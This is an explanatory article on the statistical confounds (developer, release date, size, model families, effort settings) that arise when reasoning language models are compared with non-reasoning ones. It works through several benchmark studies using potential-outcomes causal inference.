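# Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning language models: confounds, controlled designs and reporting

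## Reasoning models and what a causal effect of thinking would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one by sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers train the model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text and code. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, they adjust the weights again, on much less data, so that the model follows instructions. They train it on example answers and often also reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

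A reasoning model has had additional post-training that teaches it to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Developers use reinforcement learning, imitation, or both. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics and coding, and training makes the kinds of text that ended in correct answers more likely. In imitation, the developer trains the model on reasoning written by another model, which is a form of distillation. A non-reasoning model lacks this training. Its developer has usually tuned it to answer directly, though it may still reason in its visible answer.

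Thinking here means the reasoning text that a model generates before its final answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so thinking gives the model more computation for each question and a place to store intermediate results.

Many studies sort models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups, average each group's results on a test, and subtract to get the group gap. This gap can reflect more than the effect of thinking, because the groups also differ in developer, size, release date and training data. We need to define that effect before we can say what the gap shows about it.

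### Three ways of offering thinking

Some models think whenever they run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that tries to disable thinking in either model returns an error, and thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a reasoning effort of "none". Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

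Other models, which researchers call hybrid, have a thinking switch, a setting that turns thinking on or off, or sets its amount, without changing the weights. OpenAI still accepts "none" as the setting for GPT-6.1 Terra, and the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as models that run with thinking disabled. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks, ran two open-weight models, which anyone can download, with and without thinking: Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the user selects the mode by appending a short control token to the question.

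The third way is to publish separate models. Qwen3-4B is a hybrid, for example, but its developer also released Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. A reasoning model and a non-reasoning model are a sibling pair if one developer made both from the same base model, or supposedly the same one.

Anthropic describes thinking in its Claude models as adaptive, meaning that the model determines whether and how much to think for each request. Turning thinking on in such a model allows it to think but doesn't ensure that it does. A test of easy questions may trigger very little thinking, in which case the measured effect is that of allowing the model to think, which can be much smaller than the effect of thinking itself.

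### Potential outcomes for a language model

In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2020) introduce causal effects with the example of Zeus, a patient who dies five days after a heart transplant. If he would have lived without the transplant, then the transplant caused his death. The effect on Zeus is a comparison of two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, only one of which ever happens. The average causal effect is the mean of the individual differences over a stated population.

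Here the individual is a base model and the treatment has two parts. Let r = 1 if the developer gives the base model reasoning training and r = 0 if it gets ordinary instruction tuning. Let m = 1 if the resulting model runs with thinking on and m = 0 if thinking is off. Then Y(r, m) is the result the model would get on a given test under that combination, averaged over the test's questions and the randomness of sampling. Every base model has four such results, whether or not anyone produces them.

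An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Three matter most:

| Estimand | The question in words |
| --- | --- |
| Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | How much does thinking add in a model trained to reason? |
| Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | How much does reasoning training change the result when the model does not think? |
| Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | How much do the training and the thinking change together? |

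The third is the sum of the other two, since Y(1,0) cancels. The remaining result, Y(0,1), comes from a model without reasoning training that a user has prompted to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). A model that reasons in writing is therefore not necessarily a reasoning model.

Y(0,1) also gives a second route from Y(0,0) to Y(1,1), and the two routes can divide the total effect differently. Suppose hypothetical scores of Y(0,0) = 40, Y(0,1) = 55, Y(1,0) = 50 and Y(1,1) = 80, for a combined effect of 40 points. If the model is trained first and thinking is then switched on, training contributes 10 points and thinking 30. If the untrained model is first prompted to think and then trained, thinking contributes 15 points and training 25. The results differ because thinking adds 15 points more in the trained model than in the untrained one, and this interaction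 is counted towards whichever step comes second. The share of the gain due to thinking therefore depends on whether thinking is turned on in the trained or the untrained model.

The estimands also differ in how fully they can be observed. A researcher with a switchable model can put the same question to the same weights with reasoning on and off, whereas a doctor can't observe Zeus both with and without a transplant. Hernán and Robins give three conditions under which such a crossover experiment reveals an individual's own effect: the first treatment doesn't affect the outcome in the second period, the treatment effect is the same in both periods, and the outcome without treatment is also the same in both. They find the first condition implausible for most of the treatments in their book. A model with frozen weights that starts each run with an empty conversation meets all three, apart from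 sampling noise, which repeated runs average out. Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) is therefore about as measurable as a causal effect can be, provided the switch exists and actually stops the reasoning, since some models continue reasoning in the visible answer.

Reasoning training has no such switch, because a model's r is fixed once a company has trained and released it. We can observe what the same base model would have scored after ordinary tuning only if someone with access to that base model pays for a second training run.

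### What the group gap contains

A group gap compares Y(1,1) in one set of models with Y(0,0) in another. Write E[ · | R = 1] for an average over the models in the sample that did have reasoning training, and E[ · | R = 0] for an average over those that did not. Then

gap = E[Y(1,1) | R = 1] − E[Y(0,0) | R = 0].

Now subtract and add back one quantity, E[Y(0,0) | R = 1]. This is the average result that the reasoning models would have had if their developers had tuned them in the ordinary way and they had answered without thinking. Rearranged, the expression becomes

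gap = E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | R = 1] + { E[Y(0,0) | R = 1] − E[Y(0,0) | R = 0] }.

The first term is the combined effect of training and thinking, averaged over the reasoning models only. Statisticians call this an effect on the treated. It may differ from the effect the same training would have had on the non-reasoning models, which may be smaller or older. The second term, in braces, is selection bias, which is the difference the two groups would have shown even if neither had received reasoning training or done any thinking.

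To continue the invented example, suppose the reasoning models average 80, their unobserved Y(0,0) averages 40, and the non-reasoning models average 25. Of the 55-point gap, 40 points are effect and 15 are selection. A reader of the study sees only the 80 and the 25, and any other split that adds up to 55 would fit them equally well, including one in which training and thinking had no effect.

The identity is an old one in economics. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of Angrist and Pischke's textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, derives it for American survey data on hospital stays. People rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. The obvious explanation is that people who go to hospital were in worse health to begin with, which hides any benefit of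 the treatment. For language models the bias probably runs the other way. If developers give reasoning training mainly to their newest and most capable base models, the reasoning group would have scored higher even without it, and the gap overstates the effect of thinking. A large sample does not remove this bias. The hospital difference was 59 times its standard error and still pointed in the wrong direction.

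The identity also assumes that the non-reasoning models were observed at Y(0,0), which is not always true. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) has a separate category for models that wrote out a chain of thought despite being instructed to output a single token. For such models, the comparison group is somewhere between Y(0,0) and Y(0,1), so the first term of the gap has a different meaning.

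### Confounders, mediators and overlap

A confounder is a factor that influences both which group a model is in and the measured result. The developer is one, because companies differ both in whether they train for reasoning and in the quality of their other work. Model size and pre-training data are others. Release date is a proxy for the methods, data and hardware of its time, and does not itself make a model better. Hernán and Robins call such a variable a surrogate confounder and would usually adjust for it, because doing so removes some of the bias, though not all.

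Adjusting for a factor such as model size means comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models of the same size, then averaging the differences over sizes. If the groups' untreated results differ only because of the factors adjusted for, the selection term is zero within each level of those factors. Researchers cannot verify this from the data, however many factors they adjust for, because the check would require untreated results that nobody observed.

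A mediator lies on the path from the treatment to the result. Thinking is a mediator of reasoning training, because the training changes what a model answers by changing how it thinks. Output length is another. Unlike adjusting for a confounder, adjusting for a mediator distorts the estimate of the overall effect. If a treatment works only through one intermediate step, comparing models that are alike at that step makes the whole effect disappear. A study that matches reasoning and non-reasoning models on the number of tokens they generate therefore measures what reasoning training does apart from making outputs longer. The matching does not make the comparison of their overall results fairer, and although the study's question may be a good one, it is different from the one in the table's third row.

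In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied this kind of mediation in three hybrid models that had been post-trained with thinking off. They asked how much of the improvement in non-thinking accuracy came from the return of thinking-like behavior. They measured that behavior as the position of the model's activations along a line from its average non-thinking state to its average thinking state. Combining the old or new weights with the old or new position gives four results, two of which can be measured directly. For the other two, Liu and Honavar pushed the old model's activations toward the thinking state and pulled the new model's activations back. Across nine checkpoints that had improved and had drifted toward thinking, between 42% and 79% of the gain depended on the drift. These four results are not the four of Y(r, m), since the models already had a thinking mode before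 this round of training and the position along the line is a matter of degree. The same logic still applies, because finding out how much of a training effect ran through thinking requires intervening on the thinking as well as observing the effect.

Overlap is the condition that both kinds of model exist at each level of the factors being adjusted for. Hernán and Robins call it positivity, which requires the probability of each treatment to be greater than zero within every level that occurs in the population. Suppose a study adjusts for developer and year, and every model that some developer released in 2026 is a reasoning model. The adjusted average then needs a mean for that developer's 2026 non-reasoning models, which can't be computed because there are none. A regression will still report a number by extending a trend from other developers or other years, without any indication in the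 output that it has done so. Overlap can be checked by counting the models in each cell. The counts are often small, because every added factor divides a few dozen models into more cells. Always-on models raise the same difficulty for m, because if every request to a model runs with thinking on, its Y(1,0) appears in no dataset.

The same factor can be a confounder for one estimand and part of the treatment for another, and the most important example is post-training data. Suppose the goal is to estimate what thinking adds, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), by comparing two sibling models, only one of which thinks. The developer trained the thinking model on many extra mathematics and coding problems. Those data are the reason it thinks, but they may also have taught it mathematics that it could use without thinking. They influence both m and the result, so they confound the effect of thinking. If the goal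 is instead to estimate the combined effect of thinking and the developer's whole program of reasoning training, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), the extra problems are part of the treatment, and adjusting for them would remove some of the effect being measured.

Wang and colleagues report that the hybrid Qwen3-4B model scored 68.0% with thinking on and 23.3% with thinking off on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The separately released Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.3%. The estimated effect of thinking is therefore almost 45 points if we compare the hybrid model's two modes, but under 5 points if we compare its thinking mode with the Instruct release. Wang and colleagues warn that accuracies from different post-training lineages are not directly comparable. Here, the Instruct release had evidently learned to reason at length in its visible answers, which averaged over 9,900 tokens, so it is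 unclear whether r should be 0 or 1 for such a model.

An intermediate question is how learning from worked-out reasoning instead of direct answers affects a model when the questions are the same. For this estimand, only the form of the answers is the treatment, and the choice of questions is a confounder. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) uses this design. A single teacher model with a thinking switch answered each question twice, once with thinking on and once with it off, and the researchers trained copies of the same base models on one set of answers or the other.

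### One label, many treatments

The value r = 1 covers more than one version of the treatment, although we have so far written it as if there were only one. A potential outcome has a definite value only if the treatment has a single version or all its versions give the same result. Hernán and Robins give the example of Zeus, who would survive a heart transplant by Asclepios but die after one by Hygieia. The effect of "a heart transplant" on Zeus is therefore undefined unless the surgeon is specified.

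"Reasoning model" is a label of this kind. It covers reinforcement learning on checkable problems, imitation of a stronger model's traces, and mixtures of the two, with any amount of training and any data. These versions can work differently even when they produce the same scores. When Liu and Honavar compared Qwen checkpoints with the same non-thinking accuracy, those trained by imitation had moved more than twice as far toward the thinking state as those trained by reinforcement learning. Thinking also has different versions. OpenAI's effort settings run from "none" through "low" and "medium" up to "max", though not every model offers all of them. Anthropic sets the default at "high" for Claude Fable 5.2 and at "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5, so a benchmark that runs every model "at default settings" gives those two models different treatments under the same name. Nor is r = 0 better defined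 than r = 1, since instruction tuning also differs between companies.

The textbook pairs this requirement with a second one, that one individual's treatment should not affect another's outcome. Distillation violates the second requirement, because a non-reasoning model that has learned from a reasoning model's answers owes some of its score to its teacher's reasoning training. This applies even to the direct-answer models of Boizard and colleagues, because their teacher had learned to reason before it answered with thinking off.

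*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) addresses comparisons in which one treatment label covers many versions. It adds a second index, so that Y(a, k) is the outcome under treatment a in version k. If the version makes no difference to the outcome, a condition the paper calls treatment variation irrelevance, k can be ignored. If it does make a difference, the ordinary adjusted comparison can still have a causal meaning, but it must also adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and its version, even if that factor has no other bearing on the outcome. The paper's example is a health plan that affects both whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates. A language-model counterpart might be a developer's computing budget, which helps determine whether the developer trains a model for reasoning and, if so, by which method.

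One of their results, which fits the present case especially closely, concerns labels that an analyst creates afterwards by grouping versions together. In their illustration, 229 older adults in Chicago had scores on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, and a researcher labels those above 35 "lonely" and the rest "not lonely". After adjustment, the lonely group scores 2.44 points higher on a later scale of depressive symptoms. People in that group had different degrees of loneliness, reached in different ways, and nobody had administered "loneliness over 35" as a treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that if the adjustment is adequate, the 2.44 equals the result of an imaginary trial. In that trial, each person in one arm receives a level of loneliness drawn at random from the levels above 35 that similar people in the sample had, and each person in the other arm receives a draw from the levels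 at or below 35.

"Reasoning model" works the same way. Developers choose recipes, and someone later sorts the resulting models into two groups. With perfect adjustment, the group gap would be the expected difference between a random draw from the reasoning recipes in the sample and a random draw from the non-reasoning ones. Two careful studies with different samples could therefore report different gaps and both be right. The gap could also be positive even if some non-reasoning recipe were better than most of the reasoning recipes, provided few models in the sample used it. This interpretation also requires adjusting for every common cause of recipe and result, which is hard to judge when the recipes are unknown.

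How much this matters depends on who is asking. VanderWeele and Hernan defend averaging over versions of a treatment when a patient can choose surgery but not the surgeon, or when a health official cannot send every case to the best surgeon. Someone describing how the industry's current reasoning models compare with the rest is in a similar position to that official. A company choosing a model is in a different position, because it picks a particular model and usually an effort level too.

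Estimating the effect of reasoning requires specifying the intervention, although it may be useful to know that reasoning models do better even without knowing exactly which intervention produced the gain. Hernán and Robins consider the same issue for body weight, where many deaths might be preventable if obese people somehow lost weight. They give two reasons to specify the method. First, an unspecified intervention may be impossible, such as an instant change of body mass. Second, the confounders depend on the intervention, so we can't tell what to adjust for unless the intervention is specified. The second reason seems stronger here, because we can't decide whether to adjust for post-training data until we say whether those data are part of the treatment.

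They ask of an observational study, "what randomized experiment are you trying to emulate?" The answer need not be perfectly precise. A study of running, for example, need not specify whether runners go around the park clockwise. For reasoning models, researchers would have to specify the eligible base models, the exact post-training and thinking setting in each arm, the test, and the contrast of interest, with training randomly assigned to base models. Researchers studying one model with a thinking switch can specify all of this, and so can a laboratory that trains its own pairs of models. Researchers comparing models from many companies cannot fully specify the post-training, because each company followed its own recipe and, as Boizard and colleagues complain, the data mixtures behind the leading models are opaque.

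## Comparisons of unrelated models: family, size and release date

Comparing models from many companies is the easiest kind of study to run because researchers don't have to train anything. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 201 nazonazo from a public source. These are Japanese children's riddles that rely on puns, numbers read as words, or taking written characters apart. As a human reference, 126 people each answered 20 riddles from a subset of 120 and got 52.9% right on average.

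The researchers tested 38 models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model had one attempt per riddle, with no web search and no worked examples. The comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models covers 35 of them. On all 201 riddles, the 16 non-reasoning models got 9.42% right and the 19 reasoning models got 19.25% right. On the 120 riddles that people also answered, the figures were 7.6% and 17.6%.

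The study reports the gap as an odds ratio of 2.29 (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.64). The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. They are 0.1925/0.8075 = 0.238 for the reasoning models and 0.0942/0.9058 = 0.104 for the others, and 0.238/0.104 = 2.29. The published ratio comes from a logistic regression on individual answers, but the raw averages give the same number, so the regression seems not to have adjusted for anything besides the type of model.

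The prompt told every model to write only the answer and warned that explanations would count as errors. A reasoning model could still think beforehand, but a non-reasoning model that followed the instruction had to answer immediately. The study therefore compares Y(1,1) in one group with Y(0,0) in the other. The gap might have been smaller if the non-reasoning models had been allowed to work through the riddle in their visible answers. In a supplementary experiment, worked examples that included reasoning raised accuracy in all four models tested, significantly in two.

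Accuracy also rose with release date, but not with parameter count. GPT-5, the most recent model, scored highest and came within the confidence interval of the human average. Mizumoto and colleagues note that their comparison is observational and does not isolate why GPT-5 did so well. The ten-point gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning models has the same limitation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so the 2023 models in the sample were probably all non-reasoning. If so, some of the gap would exist even if reasoning had no effect on accuracy.

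The study also examined the thinking of four reasoning models and found many verification failures, the researchers' term for cases in which the correct answer appears in the thinking but the model gives a different one. These made up 5% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and 39% of those from Grok 4. This analysis helps show how thinking goes wrong, although a correct word can appear in a long text without being a serious candidate. It doesn't help separate the causes of the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because a model that produces no thinking has no comparable record.

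### A newer model against an older one

Other studies draw conclusions about thinking from a few named models. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, present QIMMA, an Arabic leaderboard with over 52,000 test items. On its coding problems, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking scored 63.39, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without thinking scored 54.98, despite having more than twice as many parameters (72 billion versus 27 billion). AlQadi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that coding benefits from thinking.

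Thinking may explain the lead, but Qwen3.5 is also a later generation than Qwen2.5, and better training data could have produced the same result. The lead also differs greatly between the two coding tests. The percentages correspond to 86 of 164 problems solved by Qwen3.5 against 61 by Qwen2.5 on one test, and 281 of 378 against 275 on the other. If thinking is responsible, it helped a great deal on the first test and hardly at all on the second, though both consist of short programming problems.

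QIMMA's other results provide a check, because it turned thinking on only for tasks in which a model writes out its answer. It scored multiple-choice questions from the probability the model assigned to each option, so the model could not think before answering. Of the 14 models in the main results, four have a thinking feature: three from the Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In averages of the published scores, these four lead the other ten by about 10 points on coding (48.0 against 37.7) but trail by about 22 points on science and general-knowledge questions (45.3 against 67.2), where no model was thinking.

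Thinking can't explain that 22-point difference, because none of the models were thinking. The difference comes from which models were in each group, from how reasoning training affects direct answers, or from the scoring method, which probably works badly for some models (gpt-oss-20b scored under 17% on one multiple-choice science test). Since the groups can differ this much without thinking, there is little reason to attribute the 10-point coding lead to thinking either.

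AlQadi and colleagues also conclude that thinking cannot make up for weak Arabic, because gpt-oss-20b came last. But most of the benchmarks in its average were multiple choice, and it could not use thinking on those. They describe MedAraBench as a generative task where thinking brought no gain, although their own inventory lists it as multiple choice. The missing measurement is Qwen3.5-27B's score on the same coding problems with thinking off.

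### The choice of comparator

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could replace specialists who label documents in finance, law and biomedicine. They drew 200 examples from each of five datasets labelled by experts. The reasoning models were o3-mini at medium effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The non-reasoning models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

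The paper compares each reasoning model with the best non-reasoning model on each dataset, rather than comparing group averages. It does this once with the non-reasoning models answering directly and once with them prompted to reason step by step. The comparisons use McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Two reasoning models, two kinds of baseline and five datasets make 20 tests. Two were significant at the 5% level, both comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the step-by-step baseline. The paper concludes that reasoning models offer no statistically significant improvement in most settings.

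Taking the best of the four non-reasoning models is a demanding standard. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly lucky, and the comparator can change from one dataset to the next. The published accuracies show how much this matters:

| Baseline, answering directly | Average accuracy | Lead of the two reasoning models (average 72.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four non-reasoning models | 66.5 | 6.0 |
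| Best single model overall (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 68.7 | 3.8 |
| Best model on each dataset | 70.4 | 2.1 |

Each of these baselines can be appropriate, depending on the question. Someone deciding whether to pay for a reasoning model will want to compare it with the best alternative, which they should choose using separate data. Averages are useful for describing the two groups, but neither comparison measures the effect of thinking.

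The lack of significance is also weak evidence that thinking makes no difference, because 200 examples are too few to reliably detect a gap of five points. On the biomedical dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.5% and the best direct-answer model 79.5%, but the p-value was 0.11. Release date, on the other hand, would favor the reasoning models, since both date from 2025 and all four non-reasoning models date from 2024.

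Tseng and colleagues make one comparison using the same weights on both sides. Prompting the four non-reasoning models to reason step by step lowered each one's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. This estimates Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), so it doesn't establish what thinking adds to a model trained for it. But it is better evidence than the 20 significance tests that written reasoning helps very little on these labelling tasks.

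### An invented example with two generations

As a hypothetical example, suppose an old non-reasoning model gets 30% of a test right. Being new adds 20 points to a model's score, and reasoning adds 4 in either generation. New models make up 80% of the reasoning models and 20% of the non-reasoning models.

| | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old generation | 30 | 34 | 4 |
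| New generation | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Share that is new | 20% | 80% | |
| Group average | 34 | 50 | 16 |

The reasoning group scores 16 points higher, but thinking adds only 4 of those points. The other 12 come from selection, because the share of new models is 60 percentage points higher in the reasoning group and being new adds 20 points to a model's score (0.6 × 20 = 12). Anyone who knows each model's generation can recover the 4-point effect by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models within the same generation.

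If every reasoning model were new and every non-reasoning model old, their averages would be 54 and 30, a gap of 24 points. Two cells of the table would be empty, so the two groups would not overlap in generation. The data would look the same whether thinking added 24 points and the new generation added nothing, or thinking lowered scores by 6 points and the new generation added 30.

Adjustment doesn't help here. A regression for this problem would be

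score = a + b × reasoning + c × new,

where "reasoning" and "new" are 1 or 0 for each model. If the two columns are identical, the data determine b + c = 24 but neither b nor c. Some statistical software handles this by dropping one of the columns. If it drops "new", the output shows a reasoning effect of 24 points, possibly with a narrow confidence interval. More models of the same kinds would make the interval narrower still.

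### What regression adjustment can do

The same regression works in the first version of the example, returning b = 4, because it compares models that differ in reasoning but not in generation. With real models, an analyst would include release date, size, developer and perhaps training compute. The adjusted estimate is usually better than the raw gap, but it has several limitations.

One limitation is the number of models. Suppose there are 20 of each type and that scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points among models of the same type and generation. Without adjustment, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 3.2 points. Adjusting for generation multiplies it by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between being a reasoning model and being new. If 80% of the reasoning models and 20% of the others are new, r is 0.6 and the standard error becomes 4.0, so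 the 95% interval around an estimate of 4 would run from about −4 to 12. If 19 of the 20 reasoning models are new and only one of the others is, r is 0.9 and the standard error is 7.3. The regression is still unbiased, but nearly all its information about the effect of thinking comes from two models, the one old reasoning model and the one new non-reasoning model.

Release date causes a further problem because it is continuous, so the analyst has to assume how scores depend on it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Suppose that scores on some test rose by 10 points a year before that change and 19 points a year afterwards, and that a sample's non-reasoning models all predate it. A straight line through their scores would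 underestimate the expected score two years after it by 18 points, and the regression would attribute those points to reasoning. That would be correct if reasoning training caused the acceleration, but wrong by the full 18 points if larger budgets or better data did. Distinguishing these explanations requires recent non-reasoning models, which are scarce when flagship models always reason.

Size and compute are harder to adjust for because the leading developers often don't publish them, and outside estimates can be wrong. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, states that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. There was a similar case earlier with Claude 3.7 Sonnet,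 one of the two reasoning models in the annotation study. In a note posted by Willison (2025), a writer reports that Anthropic told them, after they published an article, that this model had used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Errors in compute estimates matter when they affect one developer's models more than another's. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the error would not matter, since a regression on the logarithm of compute uses only the ratios between models. Even purely random errors leave much of the bias in place. In the invented example, suppose that the analyst has recorded the wrong generation for a random fifth of the models. Comparing models within each recorded generation then gives a gap of 12.8 points instead of 4, because 94% of the reasoning models recorded as new really are new, but only half of the non-reasoning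 models recorded as new are. Adjusting for recorded generation therefore removes only about 3 of the 12 points of bias.

Even with accurate compute figures, researchers must decide which compute to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* objects to adding pre-training and reasoning training compute together, because an operation of reasoning training seems to have brought a much larger return than one of pre-training. It estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 at high effort took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Companies' disclosed totals may combine the two. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning. Because reasoning training is part of the treatment, adjusting for such a total partly adjusts for the treatment. To estimate the combined effect of training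 and thinking, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), it is better to adjust for pre-training compute alone, but that figure is public even less often.

Another approach is to give each base model its own intercept in the regression. This controls for everything that models built on the same base share, including undocumented pre-training data and architecture. It works only for bases that have been made into both reasoning and non-reasoning models, and it requires knowing which base each model came from. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found base architectures and parameter counts for the open models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, but not consistently for the models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, many of which are proprietary.

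### Models of one family are not independent

Kim and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on HuggingFace and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

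Pairs of models from the same company agreed more in their errors than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, after adjusting for the accuracy of both models. On HuggingFace, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even across companies. A sample of leading models from different developers may therefore be less varied than it appears.

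This matters for how much a study can learn from a given number of models. Suppose a group contains n models in families of k, and the scores vary around the group's average with variance σ². Let ρ be the share of that variance that lies between families, which is also the correlation between the scores of two models in one family. The group's average then has the variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

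so the n models are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For 20 reasoning models in five families of four, the effective number of models is 20 if ρ = 0 and about 7 (20/2.8) if ρ = 0.6. If ρ = 1, all models in a family score the same, so the effective number is 5. The agreement rates of Kim and colleagues make it hard to believe that ρ is zero, but they are not estimates of ρ, because they concern particular wrong answers and ρ concerns overall scores.

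The formula applies when each family lies entirely in one group. If a family happens to be strong, all of its models then raise the same average. The situation reverses when each family contributes one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, because whatever the two share cancels in their difference. The variance of the average difference over n such pairs is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, assuming that reasoning has the same effect in every family, and it gets smaller as ρ increases. With 20 models in each group, a σ of 10 points and ρ = 0.6, the standard errors are:

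| How the 40 models are related | Standard error of the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Whole families of four in one group | 5.3 points |
| No families at all | 3.2 points |
| 20 pairs, one member in each group | 2.0 points |

Applying the formula to every sample that contains related models would therefore be a mistake, because it would penalize paired studies for the relatedness that makes their comparisons precise.

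The same reasoning applies to answers from one model. Treating the roughly 7,000 answers in the comparison as independent reproduces the riddle study's confidence interval of 1.99 to 2.64. But each model gave 201 of those answers, and a model that solves one riddle is more likely to solve others. With a correlation of only 0.05 between answers from the same model, the factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is 1 + 200 × 0.05 = 11, and the interval widens to about 1.4 to 3.7. The association survives this correction, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the riddle gap, but release date remains a good one. Mizumoto and colleagues also ran tests that treat each model's overall accuracy as one observation, which is better for comparing models, though those tests ignore families too.

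A leaderboard row often represents one setting of a model, not a separate model. *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, a page from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has separate entries for GPT-6 Astra without reasoning and GPT-6 Astra at low effort. An analyst who sorts the rows into reasoning and non-reasoning groups would count the same weights in both, perhaps several times in the reasoning group. Averaging each group would then discard the most informative comparison in the table, which is between rows that differ only in how the model was run.

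### Spread inside the reasoning group

Reasoning models differ from one another even when a comparison includes only recent models. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience and calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. The rates below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

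| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 59% |

All six models were reasoning models, and all six results are from the same autumn. Their average hallucination rate is 38%, or 22% without the three OpenAI models. If a hypothetical group of non-reasoning models averaged 30%, a study would find that reasoning models hallucinate more by 8 points with the OpenAI models included, and less by 8 points without them. When rates vary this much within a group and follow the developer so closely, the sign of the gap can depend on whose models were in the sample.

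Both Google models in the table ran at "high" effort and all the others at "max", so these results can't separate the effect of the developer from that of the effort setting. "High" is the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), whereas OpenAI and Anthropic go up to "max". The labels also don't rank the models by output length. In the firm's September tests, Argon at high effort averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra at max effort averaged 27,000. Differences in how the developers trained their models on when to decline a question seem a more likely explanation than the effort setting, but testing that would require running each model at several settings.

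The rate also has a different denominator for each model. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies only to the remaining 42%, and it answered about 5% of all questions incorrectly. For a more accurate model, the rate covers fewer and probably harder questions. An average of these rates over a group of models mixes their accuracy with their tendency to guess.

### Usage logs

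In all of these studies, the researchers gave every model the same questions. Companies that run several models have much more data in their logs of real use, but there the users choose the model. If users choose a reasoning model when a problem looks difficult, the two kinds of model get different problems.

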